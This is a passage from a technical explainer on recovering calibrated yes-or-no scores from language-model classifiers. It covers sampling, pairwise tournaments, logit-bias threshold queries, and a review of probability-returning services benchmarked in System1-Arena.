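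This gave at least 630 distinct values per dataset. To reach 98% accuracy on SST-2, the method had to reject 28.1% of the sentences, slightly more than random tie-breaking would on average. The results across all four datasets are better evidence for the method, with a stepwise area of 0.736 against 0.713 for plain stated confidence. Calibration error hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method also needs logprobs, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

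### Adding noise

Beyazit and colleagues developed random tie-breaking into a standalone method. If a model's stated probabilities include 0.85 and 0.90 but nothing in between, their method adds a random amount between 0 and 0.05 to each 0.85. This breaks the ties without moving any item above one with a higher stated probability. For Claude, it increased the number of distinct values from 15 to 18,673, so a developer could set a cutoff that flags almost any chosen number of items.

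Noise can't identify which of the tied items are more likely to be positive. AUROC already gives ties half credit, the same as a random order would get on average, so adding noise doesn't improve it. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages, adding noise to the bare verdicts would let a moderator flag exactly 60 messages, but they would be a random 60 of the 100 marked yes. Two copies of the same message could also get different scores, with one flagged and the other not.

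One version uses labelled examples to train a small neural network that turns stated probabilities and noise into a new score. The network can correct the order, for instance if items scored 0.7 are positive more often than items scored 0.8. On the combined data, the area under Claude's precision-recall curve rose from 0.73 to 0.74 with one call per item. It reached 0.79 with two calls, but with an error margin of 0.05. Training without noise also improved the ranking, so the better order comes from the labels, while the noise adds extra cutoffs.

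### Sampling the verdict repeatedly

Repeated calls can estimate the answer-token score without any stated number. If the model may write only yes or no and the temperature is 1, each reply is a yes with probability $S$. The share of yeses among $k$ independent replies then estimates $S$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{k}}$$

At $S = 0.9$, the standard error is 0.15 for four samples, 0.067 for 20 and 0.03 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many calls. Sampling works only if the replies are random, because with greedy decoding a message with a score of 0.51 would get "yes" every time.

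The estimate is also coarse, because $k$ calls can produce only $k + 1$ different shares. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that when scores are based on votes, items with the same split get the same score even if their underlying probabilities differ. A message with a score of 0.9 gets four yeses out of four in 66% of cases, and a message with a score of 0.99 does so in 96%, so four samples usually can't distinguish them.

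Saturated scores are much harder to recover by sampling. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) used Gemma to check evidence, and between 84% and 99% of the scores were so extreme that the losing word was not among the 100 most probable tokens. A closer check of 120 judgments found that the losing word had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ and a maximum of 4.2 × 10⁻⁹. Even at that maximum, it would appear about once in 240 million samples. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first, because separate runs can reach different conclusions.

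Averaging stated probabilities over several runs worked better than counting verdicts, which treats a yes at 60% the same as a yes at 95%. With four runs of Qwen3-32B, Merdjanovska and colleagues measured a stepwise area of 0.734 for the average and 0.683 for the vote count. With 20 runs of Claude, Beyazit and colleagues measured a precision-recall area of 0.78 for the average and 0.73 for the vote count. The average also took 2,291 distinct values, and the vote count took 97.

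### Learning from pairs of answers without labels

Sampling every incoming message many times is expensive. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, instead collect repeated answers once, on a set of unlabelled questions. The model answers each question twice, and the code records $B = 1$ if the answers match and $B = 0$ if they don't. One match says little about one question. But let $c$ be the chance that a new run would repeat the model's answer, and let $U$ be any score computed from the first reply. Then

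$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[c \mid U]$$

Among questions with similar scores, the share of matches estimates how often the model repeats its answer. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from the score to that share. The model then answers each new question once, and the curve converts that question's score into a confidence.

The method needs a starting score. When the service returns only words, a separate open model, Gemma 3 4B, turns the question and the reply into a list of numbers. A logistic regression then learns to predict from those numbers whether further answers will match. In the experiments, this version used 400 unlabelled questions and about 1,400 replies. Half the questions trained the regression, with five replies each, and the other half fitted the curve, with two replies each.

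Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and general questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The words-only version had an average calibration error of 0.083, compared with 0.268 for stated confidence. Asking every question 100 times gave a similar error of 0.090 but separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.836 compared with 0.705 for the words-only version.

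The guarantee covers agreement, not correctness, so consistent mistakes get a confidence near 1. The risk is greater for a yes-or-no filter than for the numbers and short phrases in these experiments, because wrong verdicts on the same message always agree. The method would report almost complete confidence for a filter that answered no to everything.

In *Clustering Zero-Shot Uncertainty Estimations*, Franck, Vennos and colleagues (2025) took GPT models' answers to yes-or-no questions from BoolQ and obtained probabilities from a separate classifier. They used these probabilities to group the answers into clusters that help users judge accuracy. Because the probabilities come from another model, they don't directly measure how sure the GPT model was.

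### Pairwise tournaments

Yoon and colleagues had the model compare items instead of scoring them. Each prompt contains two items and asks which is more likely to be positive. The results feed into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every item starts near 1,000 points. If item A with rating $e_A$ meets item B with rating $e_B$, A's new rating is

$$e_A + 32\left(w_A - \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}\right)$$

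where $w_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The fraction is A's expected chance of winning. Between equals it is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points. An item rated 1,200 has a 76% chance against one rated 1,000, so it gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing.

Every item plays once per round, and the ratings stopped improving much after 10 to 20 rounds. Yoon and colleagues tried random pairings, pairings within groups of similar rating, and a method that matches items with few links through earlier comparisons. Random pairing did surprisingly well. Their tables give these results for grammar judgments (CoLA) and for claims about clinical trials (CliniFact):

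| Model and task | F1, verdict | F1, tournament | Accuracy, verdict | Accuracy, tournament | AUROC, tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CoLA | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.634 | 0.801 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o mini, CoLA | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.928 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CliniFact | 0.502 | 0.667 | 0.491 | 0.823 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o mini, CliniFact | 0.701 | 0.753 | 0.832 | 0.873 | 0.883 |

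The paper's running text takes some figures from the wrong columns. It reports the CoLA AUROCs as F1 scores. It also reports GPT-4o mini's CliniFact accuracy of 0.832 as the verdict's F1, which makes the tournament look worse than the verdict.

The F1 and accuracy gains are probably too high because Yoon and colleagues chose the cutoff, the best round and the best pairing method on the same data they used for the results. The largest F1 gain also starts from a weak baseline. The verdict's precision, recall and accuracy imply that just under 70% of the CoLA sentences were acceptable, so answering yes every time would give an F1 of about 0.81, well above Llama's 0.671. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it is better evidence that the ratings rank items well. But the paper doesn't compare the ratings with token probabilities or other scores.

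An Elo rating predicts how often a message will win comparisons with others in the batch, not the chance that it is positive. Some message will rank highest even if every message is harmless, so the developer needs labelled examples to find the right cutoff. Each new message also needs several comparisons before its rating is useful.

### One-bit threshold queries

Some services hide the probabilities but let the caller change them. OpenAI's "logit_bias" setting adds a chosen constant to a token's logit before the model picks a token. Plaud and colleagues use this to find out whether a hidden score $S$ is above or below any threshold $t$. The code adds

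$$b_t = -\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the yes token. With greedy decoding, the model then answers yes exactly when the original logit difference, $z_+ - z_-$, is at least $\ln(t/(1-t))$, which is the same as $S \geq t$.

For a threshold of 0.9, the bias is −2.197. A message with a score of 0.85 has a logit difference of 1.73, which the bias lowers to −0.46, so the model answers no. A score of 0.95 has a difference of 2.94, which the bias lowers to 0.75, so the model answers yes. The code also adds 50 to both labels to keep other tokens out. This leaves the difference between the labels unchanged.

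Several such queries can recover the score of a single message. An earlier method by Carlini and colleagues starts with a range of logit differences, here from −15 to 15, and halves it with each call. After eight calls, the remaining range is 0.12 wide, which determines $S$ to within about 0.005 when the score is near 0.9. An estimate from eight random samples would have a standard error of 0.11.

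Plaud and colleagues studied how much a developer can learn from one query per labelled item. One answer can't give that item's score, but the developer can use all the answers together to measure the whole classifier.

#### An unbiased Brier score

For each item, the code draws a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and makes one query. It then records a loss:

- $2(1-t)$ if the item is positive and the answer is no
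- $2t$ if the item is negative and the answer is yes
- 0 otherwise

For a positive item, the answer is no whenever $t$ is above $S$. The average loss over all thresholds is therefore

$$\int_S^1 2(1-t)\,dt = (1-S)^2$$

This equals the item's squared error. For a negative item, the same calculation gives $S^2$. Suppose a harmful message has a hidden score of 0.7. In 70% of draws, the threshold is below 0.7 and the code records 0. In the other 30%, it records a number between 0 and 0.6, averaging 0.3. The overall average is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the squared distance between 0.7 and 1. Averaging the recorded losses over many items therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score without requiring any probabilities from the model.

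The random thresholds make the result noisier. For a positive item, the variance they add is

$$\frac{4}{3}(1-S)^3 - (1-S)^4$$

This has a maximum of 1/3, at $S = 0$, and negative items have the same maximum. The added variance for an average over $N$ items is therefore at most $1/(3N)$, and usually much smaller. In the earlier batch of 1,000 messages with a Brier score of 0.035, the standard error would rise from about 0.0046 with visible scores to 0.0058. Labelling about 60% more messages would bring it back to 0.0046.

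The logarithmic score has no such limit, because a confident wrong answer can add very large variance. Plaud and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing thresholds near 0 and 1 more often and weighting the answers accordingly. For a saturated Qwen model on BoolQ, this lowered the typical error of the estimate from about 1.15 to 0.26. For Llama, evenly spread thresholds worked slightly better.

#### Calibration error and temperature

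Calibration error is harder to estimate because placing an item in a bin normally takes two comparisons, one for each edge. Plaud and colleagues assign different items to different thresholds. They use the items queried at 0.6 to estimate what lies above 0.6 and those queried at 0.7 to estimate what lies above 0.7, then subtract the second from the first to estimate the bin in between. The code treats every score in that bin as 0.65.

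More bins reduce the error from this rounding but leave fewer items per threshold. With the best number of bins, the paper's upper bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/5}$, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ when the scores are visible. At those rates, halving the typical error takes 32 times as many items instead of 8 times as many. In simulations, the error shrank at about the predicted rate for a perfectly calibrated classifier and faster for miscalibrated ones. The paper doesn't prove that this rate is the best possible, so another one-bit method might do better.

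One-bit answers can also be used to fit the temperature in ordinary temperature scaling. Scaling preserves the order of scores, so an answer about whether the raw score is above a threshold also shows whether the corrected score is above the corrected threshold. One query per item is therefore enough to test every temperature. However, the most direct estimate of the log loss can lead the fit to choose a temperature that is far too high. As the temperature rises, every corrected score approaches 0.5 and the true loss approaches 0.693, but the estimate from any finite dataset goes to zero. Plaud and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the difference between the loss and the loss of a constant score of 0.5. They prove that the new estimate is unbiased for each temperature, but not that the fitted temperature converges to the best one.

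A fitted temperature doesn't change a greedy verdict. Plaud and colleagues suggest setting the service's temperature to the fitted value so that the model samples verdicts at calibrated rates. A developer can also use the fitted temperature to set a cutoff for greedy verdicts. With a temperature of 3, a corrected score of 0.1 corresponds to a raw logit difference between yes and no of 3 × (−2.197) = −6.59. Adding 6.59 to the yes token's logit makes the model answer yes whenever the corrected score is at least 0.1. This is the right cutoff for a user who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and it takes one call per message.

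#### The experiments

Plaud and colleagues tested four open models on BoolQ and on MMLU questions that they had split into true-or-false statements. The models answered A or B, and the meanings of the letters varied at random. This was a sensible precaution, because swapping the letters changed the probability of the same answer by 23 percentage points on average for Mistral and 20 for Llama. The table shows the calibration error computed from the visible scores, and how far each method's estimate typically was from it:

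| Model and data | Calibration error | One sample | Four samples | Eight samples | Stated confidence | One threshold query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, BoolQ | 0.218 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.115 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BoolQ | 0.114 | 0.305 | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.208 | 0.018 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | 0.265 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 0.346 | 0.030 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.143 | 0.057 |
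| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 0.131 | 0.164 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.110 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.060 | 0.371 | 0.073 | 0.014 | 0.404 | 0.012 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.145 | 0.274 | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.298 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.194 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Among methods that make one call per item, threshold queries were closest in six of the eight settings. The exception was Qwen, whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1, so even one sampled word approximates them well. A large number in the stated-confidence column means that the calibration of the stated numbers differed from that of the answer-token score, not necessarily that it was worse.

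The one-bit Brier score was also accurate, typically within 0.007 of the true value in every setting. With about 1,000 calibration questions, one-bit temperature fitting achieved, on average over the settings, more than 98% of the improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Reconstructing the scores by binary search took five or six calls per item to do as well.

The method assumes that the two labels are the only possible answers and that the interface accepts a bias. In 4,000 real queries, the large bias produced only A or B, and every answer was on the correct side of the threshold. Plaud and colleagues then simulated the answers in their main experiments from the models' known logits, and did not test a commercial service. Forcing the two labels also hides refusals, as any constraint does. The bias normally applies to every token of the reply, so it would disrupt any reasoning before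 the verdict. Some services that accept a bias also return logprobs, which let the developer read the score directly.

### Comparing the methods

The labels column in this table covers only the labels each method needs to produce its output. Every method needs labelled examples to turn its scores into calibrated probabilities of harm.

| Method | Calls per item | Labels needed | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
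| Stated confidence | 1 | None | Roughly 10 to 30 values |
| Stated confidence plus noise | 1 | None | Nearly one value per item, in random order within ties |
| Mean of k stated confidences | k | None | 2,291 values in the trial with 20 calls |
| Share of k sampled verdicts | k | None | k + 1 values |
| Binary agreement | 1, after about 1,400 for set-up | None | The steps of the fitted curve |
| Tournament | 5 to 10, each covering two items | Only for a cutoff | A ranking within the batch |
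| Binary search with a bias | About 5 to 8 | None | Close to the exact answer-token score |
| One-bit threshold queries | 1 | One per test item | Measures of the whole classifier, but no item scores |

If the interface accepts a bias, binary search gives the most precise score for an individual message. It can distinguish saturated scores that sampling would never separate, if the search range is wide enough. A developer who only needs a different cutoff doesn't have to recover the score, because one biased call applies the cutoff directly.

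When no bias setting is available, averaging a few stated confidences has the best support, since it beat vote counting with the same number of calls in both studies that compared them. Binary agreement is cheaper for a filter that handles many messages, but no one has shown that it works for yes-or-no verdicts. Tournaments suit a fixed batch that a team wants to review in order, but they are awkward for a live filter because each new message needs several comparisons before it gets a score.

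## Services that return a probability in place of a word

Recovering a score is hardest with models that don't return their probabilities, including some of the most capable. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, returns no logprobs and doesn't accept a custom temperature. But in 2026 developers also gained access to services that return only probabilities. The developer sends a text and questions with fixed answers, and the service returns a probability for each answer without generating text.

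Three services that return a probability in place of a word are TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's Decisions API and Microsoft-Decision-1. OpenAI released the Decisions API in beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. The API runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and accepts up to 400 questions per request. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests all three services against ordinary chat models and describes Microsoft-Decision-1 as a further-trained version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

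### One request and three kinds of question

On the day the beta opened, Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, published an example that used his own command-line plugin. With the image's web address shortened to a file name, the request is:

```
llm -m openai-decisions/gpt-6-luna -a two-pelicans.jpg -s 'Does this image contain any mammals?'
```

The plugin prints this response:

```
{"type": "predicate", "name": "evaluation", "probability": 0.0}
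```

OpenAI calls a yes-or-no question a "predicate", and the service returns the probability that the answer is yes. The developer's code can compare this number with any threshold and doesn't need a parser to search for a word. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so if the number is zero, the service or the plugin probably rounded it.

The services also accept questions with a list of options or an ordered scale. In the benchmark, lists have 2 to 255 options and scales have 2 to 10 levels. One request describes a software vulnerability and asks nine questions about it. Jev gave a probability of 1.00 to "network" as the way an attacker would reach the system. For severity, it gave 0.76 to level 4, 0.19 to level 3 and 0.02 to level 2, so a developer could use the average level as well as the most likely one.

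All three services charge only for input. Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 cost 4.2 cents per million tokens, and the Decisions API costs 10 cents. OpenAI advertises its service as ten times faster than its usual interface for generating text. Chen and colleagues measured a median of 140 milliseconds per request, compared with 1,276 for GPT-6 Luna when it wrote its probabilities as text. That is about nine times faster, but the requests to GPT-6 Luna went through GitHub Copilot, which may have added delay.

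### How System1-Arena compares the models

The benchmark's name refers to System 1, psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic judgement. Chen and colleagues apply the term to models that return probabilities directly. They collected 92,125 questions in 105 tasks from 268 public sources and used the sources' own labels. The questions ask, for example, whether a message is phishing, whether a patch fixes a bug, or which energy price will rise most in the next 90 days.

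The researchers tested 30 models and obtained the probabilities in three ways. The ten System-1 models returned them directly. For 13 open models, they read the probability of each answer label at the position where the answer starts, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the answer-token score, with "Yes" and "yes" added together. The seven closed models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote a probability for each option as text. The researchers turned off reasoning where they could and used the lowest setting for the five models that require it, including Opus.

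The main comparison covers 78,362 questions in 87 tasks, and every task has equal weight. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all the options of a question, so it runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it is twice the version used so far. A model that puts all its probability on one option gets 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Its average is therefore

$$2 \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

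The last column of the table gives this value, which is roughly the Brier score that each model's bare verdicts would get. It is approximate because some reference answers are proportions of human annotators instead of single labels.

| Model | Source of probabilities | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of bare verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Written as text | 81.1% | 0.232 | 0.378 |
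| Gemma-4-31B | Answer token | 73.9% | 0.474 | 0.522 |
| Jev 1.13 | Returned directly | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.548 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Written as text | 71.2% | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Returned directly | 70.9% | 0.369 | 0.582 |
| OpenAI Decisions API | Returned directly | 68.6% | 0.424 | 0.628 |

Jev was slightly less accurate than Gemma but had a much lower Brier score. Gemma's probabilities were only slightly better than its bare verdicts because they were saturated. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, although it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

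Chen and colleagues conclude that the best System-1 models are better calibrated than fast closed models, but the Brier score alone can't establish this because it also rewards refinement, which is how well the probabilities separate yes cases from no cases. The researchers also scored the probabilities without recalibrating them. A developer with some labelled examples could apply temperature scaling to Gemma's scores, which might close much of the gap. The benchmark therefore shows which probabilities are best without correction, but not which model's scores contain the most information.

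Claude Opus 5.5 had the best Brier score although it wrote its probabilities as text, which worked poorly for older and smaller models in earlier trials. It cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests, compared with $0.05 for Jev, but was no more accurate than Jev on the six safety and moderation tasks, which are the closest to a message filter. Opus scored 86.2% on those tasks, Jev 86.7%, Microsoft-Decision-1 82.9% and the Decisions API 81.0%. Gemma scored highest, at 88.7%. Opus was far ahead in forecasting, with 61.6% compared with 48.3% for the Decisions API, the best System-1 model.

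### Lower accuracy with a better Brier score

The Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna are the same model with different interfaces, so Chen and colleagues compared them as a pair. The Decisions API was 2.6 percentage points less accurate, but its Brier score was better by 0.037 (lower is better).

Both can happen because the Brier score depends on how much probability a model gives its wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 71 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.95. Each right answer adds 0.005 and each wrong one adds 1.805, for an average of 0.527. A second model gets 69 right but always gives its answer a probability of 0.75. Each right answer adds 0.125 and each wrong one adds 1.125, for an average of 0.435. A user who relies on the second model's probabilities is misled less, even though that model makes more mistakes.

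In this pair, more than half of the lost accuracy came from subjective questions, such as moral judgements and whether people would find a comment hateful. GPT-6 Luna scored 69.0% on these questions and the Decisions API scored 38.3%. They make up only four of the 87 tasks but account for about 1.4 of the 2.6 points lost. On the other 83 tasks, the Decisions API was about 1.2 points less accurate on average, though it was 2.8 points more accurate on routing tasks, such as choosing the right tool for a request.

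The Decisions API refuses some requests, which may explain the drop. A refused question gets no credit for accuracy, but for the Brier score, where lower is better, Chen and colleagues treat it as an even split between the options. On a yes-or-no question with one right answer, an even split scores 0.5, close to GPT-6 Luna's average of 0.461. On a question of opinion, it can score much lower. If 60% of the annotators said yes, an even split scores 0.02, while a model certain of yes scores 0.32. Refusing such questions would lower the accuracy and could improve the Brier score.

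If refusals were the whole explanation, the service would have had to refuse about 44% of the subjective questions. That seems high, because its accuracy on the safety tasks, which contain plenty of offensive text, was only 5.5 points below GPT-6 Luna's. If some of the improvement in Brier score does come from questions the service didn't answer, more cautious probabilities explain only part of it.

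Further training improved both accuracy and Brier score for Microsoft-Decision-1, which was 5.6 points more accurate than Qwen3.5-9B and had a Brier score 0.091 lower. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, an open System-1 model made from Qwen3.8-27B, gained 2.9 points in accuracy and lowered the Brier score by 0.048. Training for this kind of output doesn't always help, though. CLM-v0.1-8B was 17.8 points less accurate than the Qwen3-8B model it came from, and its Brier score was also worse.

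### What reasoning does to the scores

Chen and colleagues also let four open models reason before answering. Each model wrote one chain of reasoning per question, up to 2,048 tokens long. The researchers cut the chain at different lengths, closed it, and read the probabilities of the answer labels at the next position.

With the full 2,048 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, above Jev's, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Its average confidence in the chosen option rose from 81.4% to 97.4%, so its overconfidence grew from 11 to 22 percentage points. As in the earlier experiments, written reasoning pushed the model's scores close to 0 or 1. By the formula above, its verdicts alone would score about 0.596 without reasoning and 0.488 with it, so using the probabilities lowered the Brier score by 0.205 without reasoning but by only 0.058 with it. Reasoning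 helps a developer who wants the most right answers at a threshold of 0.5, but one who needs other thresholds would have to recalibrate the scores or estimate them from repeated runs.

Limiting reasoning to a small number of tokens made some models less accurate. With a limit of 128 tokens, the accuracy of DiffusionGemma, a model that writes text in blocks, fell from 69.7% to 56.3%. It also fell by 13.5 points when the reasoning was left empty, so the prompt for reasoning mode was enough to cause the loss. This was apparently because the model was about to continue reasoning when the researchers read its answer. A developer who reads answer tokens should therefore check that reasoning mode is turned off, since cutting the reasoning short is not enough.

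### Missing answers

Services that return probabilities sometimes leave a question unanswered. The benchmark includes 6,943 questions about single steps in the work of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. These include questions about whether a step was correct or whether the task is finished. Jev left 13.2% of the 6,943 questions unanswered and Microsoft-Decision-1 left 13.7%, compared with 0.1% each for the Decisions API and GPT-6 Luna.

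Long inputs probably caused the missing answers. According to the appendix, Chen and colleagues sent requests in full to all but two System-1 models, and records of an agent's work can be very long. They shortened the inputs for those two to at most 512 tokens for one and 2,048 tokens per text for the other, and the models left 0.1% and 0.0% of the questions unanswered. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, which ran on the researchers' own computers, left the same share unanswered as Microsoft's service, so a provider's content filter is an unlikely explanation.

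The missing answers affect the comparison because Chen and colleagues mark them as wrong. On the agent questions, Jev's accuracy was 67.8% and the Decisions API's was 67.2%. If the missing answers were spread evenly over the tasks, Jev would have been right on about 78% of the questions it answered. That figure overstates how well Jev would do on the full set if the longest records are also the hardest. Still, the two services reach similar totals in different ways. Jev is often right when it answers but can't process some long inputs, while the Decisions API answers nearly everything and makes more mistakes.

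The same rule weakens one of the paper's main findings, that all five System-1 models did worse on agent questions than the models they were paired with. Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 2.7 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B, which answered every question. Microsoft-Decision-1 would have closed that gap by correctly answering about one in five of the questions it left unanswered. For Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, one in eleven would have been enough. Their lower scores may therefore reflect limits on input length rather than poorer judgement.

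A developer can shorten or split an input that is too long, but a refusal needs a different fallback. Chen and colleagues found that resending a refused request to the Decisions API produced the same refusal.

### Decisions in sequence

The benchmark also has 138 environments in which each decision affects the next, including web shopping, coding, games and driving. Some of them keep changing while the model decides, so a slow model acts on old information. Jev succeeded in 17.4% of attempts, the Decisions API in 16.9%, GPT-6 Luna in 22.9% and Gemma-4-31B in 32.9%.

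Accuracy on single steps predicted these results poorly. Jev, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and Qwen3.5-9B all scored 67.8% on the agent questions, but their success rates were 17.4%, 26.5% and 5.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate because a wrong decision changes every later situation.

At each step in these trials, the software carried out the option with the highest probability, however small its lead, so well-calibrated scores couldn't help. A real system could instead stop and ask a person when the probability is low, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much that would help.

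### Calibration on a developer's own data

A service can do well on average over 87 public tasks and still give miscalibrated scores for a particular filter. Chen and colleagues balanced the classes in tasks about rare events, but in a real filter perhaps one message in a hundred is harmful. If a score of 0.9 is calibrated on an even mix, Elkan's formula converts it to a probability of about 8% at a base rate of 1%. The benchmark results don't reveal which base rate a service's scores are calibrated to for a new question. Many of the sources are also public and several years old, so some of the items may have been in the models' training data, and the models may do worse on new ones.

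The services can change too. Chen and colleagues tested the Decisions API during its beta, so their figures may not hold for the version released on 22 October. In September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and it advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Even a change that makes a model more accurate can shift its scores and make an old threshold wrong.

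A developer can check a service's probabilities against a few hundred labelled messages from the filter's own traffic and repeat the check after every update. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, Platt scaling works on them as it does on answer-token scores. A returned 0 or 1 has no finite logit, so the code must first replace it with a value such as 0.001 or 0.999.
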